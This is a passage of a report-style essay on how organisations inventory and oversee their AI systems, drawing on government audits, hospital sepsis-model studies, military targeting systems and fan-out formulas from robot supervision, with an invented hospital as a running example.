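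Some of this research could support running fewer systems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. An organisation that paid for all 15 would have got less accurate answers than one that used only the best model, but the second organisation would have had to know in advance which model was best. The studies of language models in this group also mostly gave every model the same question, whereas a hospital's ten tasks are all different.

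Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend shared algorithms more directly. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They argue that if a fixed number of firms each hire one person, sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many candidates end up without a job. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm's ranking determines the results. But they accept that a single algorithm loses information that a varied set would provide, unless someone can combine that set into one algorithm.

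The point about detection applies to a hospital, where complaints from ten departments on the same morning would quickly lead engineers to the shared model. The argument about fixed numbers applies only in part. If a triage tool wrongly moves one patient down the reading list, another moves up, but the number of missed sepsis cases is not fixed, so a shared fault can add to it without helping anyone.

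The hospital therefore has most reason to avoid using the same model for a system and for the check meant to catch its errors. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) discusses an investment process in which 21 agents build portfolios and review each other's work. If all of them run on one language model, their apparent variety can become "a single hidden bet". The paper recommends using several models and adding conventional calculations that don't depend on a language model. The hospital could similarly let one general model draft its discharge letters while a simple program compares every dose with the prescription record.

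## Does an organisation know which AI systems it runs?

The invented hospital can check the doses in its discharge letters only if it knows that a model is drafting the letters. All four views on oversight depend on an organisation knowing which systems it runs. It can't name an overseer for a system that nobody has reported, put that system in a tier, attach monitoring software to it or retire it.

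Audits are the best test of whether an organisation knows which AI systems it runs, because auditors can look for systems missing from its list. The most detailed audits cover governments. Evidence on hospitals, banks and companies comes mostly from surveys, in which people describe the systems they already know about.

### An audit of the American tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 active ones in June 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the 2025 list and reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the IRS had started 84 of the 126 in the previous three years. Its use of AI had therefore grown, but some of the apparent growth came from the IRS finding older uses late. Forty-three uses had begun before August 2022 but did not appear on the internal list until 2023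 or later. On those figures, the first list covered about 10 of the 53 uses that had begun by then.

Officials blamed some of the delays on changing rules and the time it took to explain them to staff. For instance, agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. Even so, some of the delays are hard to excuse. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool to detect possible insider threats among the users of its systems, but it was not listed until June 2025.

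Other systems were not on the list. The contractor ID.me used AI, including biometric identification, to verify taxpayers' identities. The agency's criminal investigators had several contracted tools that gather online information to build cases. An error in either could seriously harm someone. GAO's auditors found these omissions by reading documents and interviewing officials. This method can find examples, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many other systems are missing.

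Many of the systems on the list had poor records. Sixty-two entries had at least one fault. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development. Staff had reviewed each entry in 2024, but the IRS suspended these reviews in early 2025 after cutting the team. Officials said they would rather accept an entry with only a name, a contact and a business unit than have no entry. That is a sensible way to learn that a tool exists, but a committee needs more information to choose a risk tier. The IRS agreed with the recommendations on its inventory, but GAO (2026) still lists them as open.

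### The American federal inventory

Agencies send their lists of AI uses to the White House budget office (OMB), which publishes them together. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its work. Agencies must list planned uses, pilots, running systems and recently retired ones, including AI inside other software, but can leave out most basic and applied research. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not take part.

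The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60 percent of the uses with a reported stage were pilots or at an earlier stage. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that about 9 percent had already been retired, which leaves roughly a third in full operation.

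Even the growth rate is uncertain. Brookings reports a rise of 69 percent in a year, and GovExec reports 105 percent. GovExec starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, but FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives 2,133 for that year, which fits the Brookings figure. The lower number may come from an earlier version of the 2024 list.

NASA's entries are a good reason not to rely much on either rate. FedScoop reported that a consolidated list in 2023 had 33 NASA uses, while GAO's auditors counted 375 public ones. NASA then disclosed 18 uses for 2024 and 425 for 2025. A spokeswoman said the last jump came from reporting research and development that NASA had previously left out, and that its actual use had not changed much. If the 2024 total was 2,133, NASA accounts for 407 of the 1,478 added entries, more than a quarter.

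In that earlier audit of 23 civilian agencies, GAO told 15 of them to correct their inventories. The Small Business Administration published none from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, and its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses. In September, the agency's inspector general called for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

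### High-impact uses and the April deadline

Agencies have to report whether each high-impact system in full use meets the minimum practices that Memorandum M-25-21 requires, such as testing and monitoring. Brookings found that agencies left out some of the required information for more than 85 percent of these systems. If the field on testing is blank, a reader of the inventory can't tell whether anyone tested the system.

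Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the practices or stop using the systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 high-impact systems in full use, so the 85 percent figure may overstate the current gap. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the practices. Five departments, including Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, neither replied nor posted an updated list.

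Some agencies avoided the requirements by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two office assistants. These may have been fair corrections, since an office assistant seems unlikely to be high-impact. But across the government, agencies marked 110 uses as presumed high-impact and then decided that they weren't. A common reason, according to Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings, was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

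That test is hard to apply when software advises a person. The radiologist in the invented hospital makes every diagnosis herself, so a manager could argue that the scan-triage tool is never the principal basis for one. Yet the tool affects how soon she reads a scan, because any scan it fails to flag waits in the ordinary queue. An inventory can therefore include the right system and still lead the organisation to neglect it.

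### The Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense started with a weaker list. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the department's first AI inventory excluded classified activities and that the department had no overall plan for producing a complete one. Officials promised to fix the gaps in later phases. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) describes planned software, the AI Inventory Portfolio Analytics Tool, to support later versions of the inventory.

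GAO has since closed its recommendation for a plan because the department supplied a roadmap with milestones and dates, but the roadmap is not evidence that the list is complete. In its August 2025 update, GAO left open another recommendation, to define which parts of the department are responsible for what in their joint AI work. An inventory depends on this division of responsibility, since two commands that share a system may each expect the other to list it.

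### A count of Dutch government systems

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), the Dutch state's independent auditor, asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used or had used. All 70 replied, according to its report *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. They declared 433 systems. DutchNews (2024) reports that 120 were in regular use and 167 were in experiments. Organisations had presumably dropped most of the other 146.

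In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the organisations said they had not weighed the benefits of more than half of their AI systems against the risks. Only 5 percent of the systems, or about 22, were in the public Algorithm Register. The government set up this register after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which algorithms helped single out people as possible fraudsters and officials wrongly accused thousands. Experiments and abandoned tools arguably don't need a public entry, but even among the 120 systems in regular use, at most 22, or 18 percent, were registered.

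The auditors also found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. That fits the American experience, although neither case shows how often agencies act on this incentive.

The total of 433 is probably too low. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked each of the 70 organisations for its inventory, then held in-depth interviews with 11 of them (slides, 2024). A ministry could report only the systems its head office knew about. When GAO's auditors went through documents at the IRS, they found systems that a similar request had missed.

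In August 2025, the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that organisations were still not registering enough of their systems, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

### Surveys of hospitals, banks and companies

Chang and colleagues' figures come from an American hospital survey published by the federal health-technology office ASTP (2025). The survey measures how many hospitals use predictive AI (71 percent in 2024) but not how many systems each one has. The survey also covers evaluation, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 82 percent of the hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy and 74 percent for bias. A hospital that tested only its sepsis alert could count towards both figures.

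An earlier study, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, asked about local checks. It covered more than 2,400 hospitals in 2023, of which 65 percent used AI or predictive models. Of those users, 61 percent had tested accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had tested for bias. The rise a year later to 82 percent for accuracy and 74 percent for bias may be real, or it may partly come from counting checks that used someone else's data.

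The 2024 survey covered only predictive models in hospitals' record software, so it leaves out many other AI systems. It would include the invented hospital's sepsis alert, but not its discharge-letter tool or a scan-triage tool that runs only in the radiology department's own software.

British financial firms seem to have more trouble understanding their AI than listing it. In late 2024, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 percent of firms used AI or machine learning. Outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, up from 17 percent two years before. Foundation models, the large general models that firms adapt to many tasks, made up 17 percent of uses, which could also include some from outside suppliers. The survey covered 118 firms, and nearly half of those using AI said they only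 partly understood it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

These answers came from the firms themselves, and no auditor checked for systems they had forgotten. A new survey also asks about agents. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the results are expected by the end of the year. The new survey is voluntary, so the firms that know least about which systems they run may be the least likely to answer.

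The newest figures for companies more generally come from *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. It reports that organisations are using AI in more business functions, with tools ranging from chatbots to agents. The online survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, and 36 percent of respondents worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Across organisations of all sizes, 12 percent of respondents reported scaling agents in IT and 3 percent in manufacturing. "Scaling" could mean five agents or 5,000, and a respondent in finance may not know much about what the engineers have built.

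### Why two honest counts can differ

Suppose the invented hospital's 40 systems include 12 features of its record software, 8 pilots, 5 tasks that run on one language model and 3 tools that staff set up without approval. To keep the sums simple, no system belongs to more than one of these groups.

| Counting rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Count every use | 40 |
| Leave out unapproved tools | 37 |
| Count the language model once | 36 |
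| Leave out pilots | 32 |
| Leave out features of the record software | 28 |
| Apply all four restrictions | 13 |

A manager could truthfully report 13 or 40 AI systems, depending on the rule used to count them. The difference matters most when someone compares two hospitals, or the same hospital in different years, without checking that the counts follow the same rule.

People disagree about these rules even when they have the same facts. The IRS used a model to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other business units later used it to select returns for audits of suspected non-compliance. The IRS listed all three uses as one entry because their goals were similar. GAO wanted separate entries because the risks and the taxpayers affected could differ in each unit. GAO has the better argument for oversight, because an overseer who knows the research programme may know nothing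 about how the other units treat the taxpayers the model selects.

A single entry can cover far more than three uses. FedScoop quotes Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, as saying that more than three-quarters of large agencies had each deployed at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If one in 100 of those employees relied on the chatbot for a different regular task, an agency would have at least 100 uses under one product name.

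OMB accepts some of this loss of detail to keep the list workable. It lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, however many offices have them, unless a use is high-impact. The 20 include drafting documents and sorting incoming email. If the invented hospital adopted the same rule, it could report its discharge-letter tool only as document drafting and a referral-letter agent only as email sorting. Each would get its own entry only if someone noticed that it affects patients.

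Unapproved tools are the hardest to count. Official inventories and surveys depend on people declaring what they use, and an administrator who has broken a rule by setting up an agent has a reason not to declare it. None of the totals above can therefore serve as an estimate of how many unapproved tools exist.

### Ways to find the missing systems

Asking staff takes little effort, and they can explain what a tool is for. But they may not realise that a feature in familiar software uses AI, or that the request applies to them. The IRS's policy clearly required staff to report all AI, and some officials still misunderstood it.

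Purchasing records don't depend on anyone's memory. They would probably have led the IRS to ID.me and to the investigators' tools, because contractors supplied both. How much they reveal varies a great deal between organisations. Contractors had helped to develop 72 percent of the American federal systems in full use for which Brookings had details. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided only a third of uses, so a bank that relied on its contracts could miss most of what it runs. Contracts also tend to name a product rather than a task, and a supplier can switch on a new feature without a new purchase to record.

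An organisation also needs staff who can interpret the contracts. In 2025, IRS officials struggled to answer questions about some of the agency's contracts because the procurement staff who knew the technical details had left.

Network logs record which outside services an organisation's computers contact. They could reveal that someone in the referrals office sends text to an AI company every morning, even if she has told nobody. They would not show a tool on her own phone, or a model that runs entirely on the hospital's servers. A feature inside the record software is also hard to spot, because its traffic may go to the same supplier as everything else in the record. A log entry seldom shows whether the text was meeting minutes or a patient's discharge letter.

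The administrative settings of software that the hospital manages can fill some of these gaps. They may list which AI features are on, which agents staff have created and who created them, but they cover only accounts that the hospital controls. Searching them can also feel like surveillance to staff, and if the hospital punishes the first people it catches, others will probably use AI on their phones instead.

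A hospital can estimate how many systems are missing from both of two lists by comparing them. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations, marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one list has *a* systems, the other has *b*, and *m* are on both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. Suppose staff declare 28 systems, and a search of contracts and logs finds 25, of which 20 are also on the staff list. The hospital has found 33 systems, and the estimated total is 28 × 25 / 20 = 35, so an estimated two are missing from both lists.

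The hospital actually has 40 systems. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a system more likely to be on the other, but a sepsis alert with a contract and a project team will be on both, while an agent on an administrator's phone will be on neither. The hospital should treat 35 as a likely minimum. It could look for the rest by asking people how they do their work instead of which AI they use, since an administrator who would never report "a task-specific agent" might readily explain how she handles referrals.

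## Can overseers keep track of the context in which each system works?

Once the invented hospital has found its referral-letter agent, an overseer has to learn how the agent fits into the department's work. The inventory might give its purpose only as "sorts referral letters". She needs to know that it sorts them into urgent and routine, that family doctors send the letters as scans and emails, and that two booking clerks use the result. She also needs to know what the clerks do next, because that affects how long an urgent letter waits if the agent marks it as routine. It waits up to a day if a nurse reads every routine letter within a day, but up to six weeks if nobody reads the routine pile for that long, even if the agent makes the same number of mistakes in both cases.

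The overseer also needs to know which changes could make the agent unreliable. Family doctors might adopt a new form, the hospital might open a clinic with its own rules for urgent cases, or the supplier might replace the underlying language model.

Even a system's purpose can be hard to establish. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, suggest seven questions for clinicians to ask about any AI tool, including exactly what the model predicts. They cite an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with their care. Its developers had trained it to predict future costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had incurred lower costs than other patients who were equally ill, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm overlooked many who needed help. An overseer who knew only that the tool "identifies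 high-need patients" would have had no reason to check whether it was overlooking them.

### Moving a model to another hospital

Researchers often use AUROC to judge models that predict illness. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, built nine models to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at three German hospitals. All nine had the same design, but the researchers trained each one on records from the hospital where it would run. The hospitals used the models in daily practice in the first half of 2021, and the researchers compared the logged predictions with the discharge diagnoses.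 The average AUROC was 0.942, close to the 0.948 they had scored on old records.

The researchers then used the logs to test each model on patients from the other two hospitals, without installing it there. The average AUROC fell to 0.863. This means that, given one patient with the condition and one without, a model would rank them in the wrong order about 6 percent of the time at its own hospital and about 14 percent elsewhere. A kidney model built at a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen did worst, with its AUROC falling by 0.205 on patients in Stuttgart.

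Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, which developed the models and has an interest in showing that hospitals need locally trained ones. The models also look better when tested at discharge, because by then the record contains most of what happened to the patient. At the end of the first day, when a warning would be more useful, their average AUROC in live use was 0.831. But the cross-hospital test may have been easier than actually moving a model to another hospital, since all nine models read records in the same format.

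Some models do work well outside the hospital system they came from. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a sepsis model from Duke Health in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community hospital group. The model's AUROC was above 0.9 at all four sites. A hospital therefore has to test an outside model on its own patients rather than assume it will fail.

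An overseer also has to know how staff use a system before she can interpret their feedback. Sun and colleagues collected 134 responses from staff in Stuttgart as they closed kidney alerts. In 38 percent of cases, staff already knew about the risk, sometimes because they closed the alert long after it had appeared. They called 37 alerts false. Twenty of those patients had since been discharged and had their diagnoses coded, and 4 of the 20 had acute kidney injury. Counting every dismissal as an error by the model would make it look worse than it was.

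### The same models over four years

A model can also become less suitable over time for the hospital that uses it. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained models for the same three conditions on older records and tested them on later years (*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, 2024). They used about 190,000 cases from a community hospital in Nürtingen and 181,000 from the Bad Oeynhausen centre. Their sepsis results show that a single measure can miss a lot.

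| Sepsis models | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nürtingen: cases with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Nürtingen: cases with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Nürtingen: AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Bad Oeynhausen: cases with an alert | not tested | 12.8% | 12.5% | 12.8% |

In Nürtingen, sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, and the model ranked patients about as well. But the share of cases with an alert rose by 45 percent, and the number of cases with an alert for every case of sepsis rose from about seven to about ten. The AUROC can stay the same when this happens because it depends only on the order of the scores. If all the scores rise together, their order doesn't change, but more of them pass the alert threshold.

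The researchers think the extra alerts probably came from longer patient records, which gave the model more observations. That can't be the whole explanation, because records also grew in Bad Oeynhausen without an increase in alerts. The rise in Nürtingen began before the COVID-19 pandemic, so an overseer who blamed the pandemic would have been wrong.

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found no significant change in the models' net benefit, a measure that credits detected cases and penalises false alarms. They concluded that the models had remained clinically useful. But they simulated the alerts from old records, so they could not measure how nurses would have reacted to 45 percent more alerts. Drift tests that checked only the AUROC would not have detected this increase, but a test of the alert rate could have.

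### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of this kind involved a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical records software. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 7 percent involved sepsis. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis, and raised alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalisations.

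For every 1,000 hospitalisations, those figures mean about 70 with sepsis and 180 with an alert. The model would have detected about 23 of the 70 sepsis cases and missed 47, and about 157 alerts would have been false.

Epic's fact sheet reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. But *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan institute IHPI, quotes one of the researchers saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to clinicians, so the fact sheet could be accurate under Epic's definition of sepsis and still mislead them.

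Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, the hospitals that may have most needed a good sepsis alert.

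Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital group can tune it to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare the sites, the researchers set each alert threshold at the score that would detect 60 percent of sepsis cases.

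| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three hospitals. A nurse or overseer who moved between them would have to relearn what the number means and ask which version the new hospital runs, even though the product has the same name. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

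Performance also varies within a hospital group. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, in which clinicians did not see the scores. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. For whole hospital visits, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis the researchers used. An overseer in intensive care who had only one figure for the hospital could easily trust the alert too much.

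### Military systems that raise different problems

Armed forces use AI in planning, intelligence, targeting and maintenance, often with less time to check the output than a hospital has. The British directive JSP 936 calls for "appropriate" human oversight, but what is appropriate depends on the system. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that people should stop judging "military AI" as one thing, because a criticism of one system may not apply to another.

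They compare two systems that process intelligence. Clearview AI sells facial recognition software, which could match the wrong person and may be less accurate for some groups of people. Primer sells software that transcribes, translates and summarises intercepted speech. A speaker's appearance doesn't affect it, but it might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. An overseer of the facial recognition software needs to know whose faces it gets wrong, and an overseer of Primer's software needs help from someone who speaks the dialect.

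A weapon that picks its own target after losing contact with its operator raises other questions, mostly about reliability. Wood and colleagues discuss a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software learned from more than 800,000 images. They point out that this is less than ten hours of film, and ask whether it is enough. An overseer would also want to know whether the images showed the weather and terrain in which soldiers will use the missile.

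The paper focuses on types of system and leaves most questions about particular deployments to other research. An overseer needs to know more than the type. Clearview offered its software to Ukraine without specifying how the country would use it, and Wood and colleagues think likely uses include identifying the dead and screening people at checkpoints. A false match could mean that a family is wrongly told a relative has died, or that soldiers detain an innocent person. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligence system and a targeting system can make exactly the same mistake, and that how serious it is depends on what the output is for.

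### The work of integrators

Somebody has to connect what developers know about a system with what its users know about their work. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) calls the people who do this integrators. They may be project managers, lawyers, engineers or specialists in how people use software. They fit the system into an organisation's existing work, tell developers what users need, and teach users what the output means. The paper is about AI that advises governments on whether to go to war, but hospitals and banks need people to do similar work.

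One of the paper's examples does not involve AI. In 2025, senior American officials discussed an imminent military operation in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist because an official's phone had stored the wrong number for a contact. The encryption worked, but nobody had checked whether the app on an ordinary phone was suitable for such a discussion. Müller and colleagues believe that well-trained integrators would have noticed the danger.

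Integrators also have to deal with users who want a system to be simpler than is safe. When the American military tried a planning tool in 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter a plan and avoided the more complicated method the tool needed. An integrator can ask developers to remove unnecessary steps, and can explain to users why the remaining ones matter.

An integrator's job is difficult partly because the users may be generals or ministers. They can overrule an integrator, or dismiss one who works as an outside consultant, so integrators may keep quiet about problems. People also tend not to notice integrators who do their job well, so a hospital might readily cut the post to save money.

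Müller and colleagues list ten headings for integrators to consider, from whether to use a system to what to do in an emergency. They apply these to an imaginary government that wants advice from an off-the-shelf language model. The integrator would investigate the model's training data, warn users about situations it can't handle, watch for updates to it, and set up a way to shut down all use of it. The example makes the job clearer, but it does not test whether organisations with integrators make fewer mistakes.

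### Lavender and Gospel

The military systems that have attracted the most criticism recommend targets. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel's Lavender is essentially a database of people. It gives each person a risk score based on phone calls, message data, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Gospel does a similar job for buildings, tunnels and infrastructure, using drone footage, intercepted communications and other surveillance.

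Most of the public information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence personnel. One of those journalists, Yuval Abraham, reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that officers in the Gaza war spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to check that the target was male. He also described a third system, which signalled when a marked person entered his family home.

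The Israeli military disputes this account. It says a person must approve every strike, and it has played down the software as a glorified spreadsheet. In a statement the Guardian published the same month, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Both sides say that a person approves each target, but they disagree about how much that person checks. Even a 20-second review technically counts as approval. To settle this, investigators would need the military's records of how long each review took, which evidence officers opened and how often they rejected a recommendation.

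Twenty seconds would leave little time to consider context. Frequent changes of address might suggest that someone is hiding when most people stay at home, but they are much weaker evidence once bombing has forced many civilians to move. It is not publicly known whether the military adjusted the scores for this, and a reviewer who saw only the total score could not tell.

### How one output becomes the next reviewer's evidence

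Suppose an analyst receives a name with a high score and adds it to a list. A planner sees that an analyst has approved the name, and finds an address. A commander then receives the name, the address and two approvals. Both approvals may depend on the original score, even though they look like separate evidence, and the commander may never see the phone records the score was based on.

The number of errors that get through depends on what each person checks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong. If the analyst, planner and commander each examine the original evidence and independently detect half of the remaining errors, about 12 wrong names get through. If only the analyst examines the evidence and the other two trust the earlier approvals, 50 get through.

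The first version of the Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the patient's score. A nurse might then take the resulting alert as an independent second opinion, even though the doctor's own suspicion had contributed to it. Wong and colleagues list this input among the possible reasons for the model's poor results.

The second version may still rely partly on doctors' suspicions of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues recalculated its results using only predictions made before doctors first ordered a lactate test, a blood test they often use when they suspect sepsis. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under the definition of sepsis that the hospital group had used to train the model, though a different mix of patients may explain part of the drop. Wong and colleagues ran a similar check at their four sites and found a much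 smaller drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

An organisation can reduce this problem by recording with each approval what the person looked at. A commander learns much more from "approved after reading the messages" than from "approved". An alert could also list the inputs that raised the score, so the nurse would know if the score was partly based on the doctor's opinion.

### Ways to keep overseers informed

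The cheapest remedy is probably a one-page fact sheet for each system, covering its purpose, data source, users, known risks and how its output is used. The Epic case shows the risk of copying the supplier's figures, so a useful sheet would also include the hospital's own results, the definition behind them, the alert threshold, the software version and the date of the last check. For an off-the-shelf language model, the hospital might have to write most of the sheet itself, because Müller and colleagues report that developers provide practically no documentation for this kind of use.

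Fact sheets go out of date, so the hospital also needs change notices. Before replacing a test, for example, the laboratory manager would look up which AI systems use the result and tell their overseers. If each of the 40 systems has five important facts and each changes once every two years, there will be 100 changes a year, or about two a week. That is manageable if the inventory lists the right dependencies. But notices work only for changes that somebody decides to make or sees happening. In Nürtingen, alerts increased gradually over several years, and there may have been no particular day when anyone could have sent a notice.

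An integrator could spot some changes that nobody reports. If she attended the laboratory's planning meetings, she might hear that it planned to leave delayed results blank, which the sepsis alert would misread. An earlier version of the integrators paper, *Integrators at War* by Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), recommends compulsory training for integrators, organised discussions with users and minimum standards for the job. These measures seem sensible, but the hospital would also need written records, or it would lose much of what the integrator knew when she left.

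Overseers could also rotate through the teams that use their systems. An overseer who sat with the booking clerks for an hour might learn that nobody reads the routine pile, which no accuracy figure would show. But spending a day each quarter with the users of each of the 40 systems would take 160 days a year. Limiting the visits to the four high-risk systems would reduce that to 16.

None of the hospital studies above tested whether change notices, integrators or rotation helped overseers catch more errors. The Michigan researchers in effect checked Epic's fact sheet and found it a poor guide to the model's performance at their hospital. The better-tested remedy is to fit a model to local patients and measure its performance on them before relying on it. Sun and colleagues found that locally trained models did much better than models trained elsewhere. Epic's second version also improved,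 but this is less clear evidence for local training because Epic changed the model's design at the same time.

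## How many systems can one person oversee?

An overseer who checks a model against local patients and visits the ward where it runs has less time for other systems, so an organisation has to decide how many to give her. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real jobs. Researchers who study robots and drones have studied a similar question for more than twenty years. They use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can supervise without performance falling below a set level.

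### A formula from robot supervision

The usual formula uses two lengths of time. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a person can ignore a machine before its performance drops below the acceptable level. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long she needs to restore performance to that level.

Suppose the neglect time is 50 minutes and the interaction time is 10. When the supervisor has dealt with one machine, she has 50 minutes before it needs her again. In that time she can deal with five others for 10 minutes each. Fan-out, *FO*, is those five plus the machine she started with:

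*FO* = *NT* / *IT* + 1 = 50 / 10 + 1 = 6

If each machine needs 10 minutes of the supervisor's time every hour, she can oversee at most six. Six would leave her no spare time, and would work only if the machines needed her one after another, without overlapping. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which operators who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. Seventy percent of an hour is 42 minutes, which is enough for four machines.

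In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood defined the measure slightly differently, as the time a robot stays active after a command divided by the interaction time. They chose activity because it is easier to observe than neglect, but the two can differ greatly. A car is active nearly all the time its driver is steering, yet she can hardly neglect it, so her fan-out is about 1. Many AI systems are active all day without anyone touching them. The invented hospital's sepsis alert would go on producing scores for months after a broken connection had made them useless, so an overseer could tell almost nothing from its activity about how long it can safely be left.

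### Time that machines spend waiting

A machine that needs help may not get it at once. The supervisor may be busy with another machine, or she may not have noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays together as waiting time, *WT*, and put the total in the formula:

*FO* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If waiting adds 5 minutes in the earlier example, fan-out falls from 6 to 50 / 15 + 1, or about 4.3.

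Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the supervisor changed their routes and schedules when targets or threats changed. Everyone did one 30-minute session with 7 such changes and another with 13. The researchers also compared four versions of the supporting software, with three people using each. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the supervisor vetoed this within 30 seconds. The researchers call this management by exception, although the software warned supervisors of every shot, not only of problems.

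In the busier session, including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 percent even with the most automated version of the software, and by up to 67 percent with other versions.

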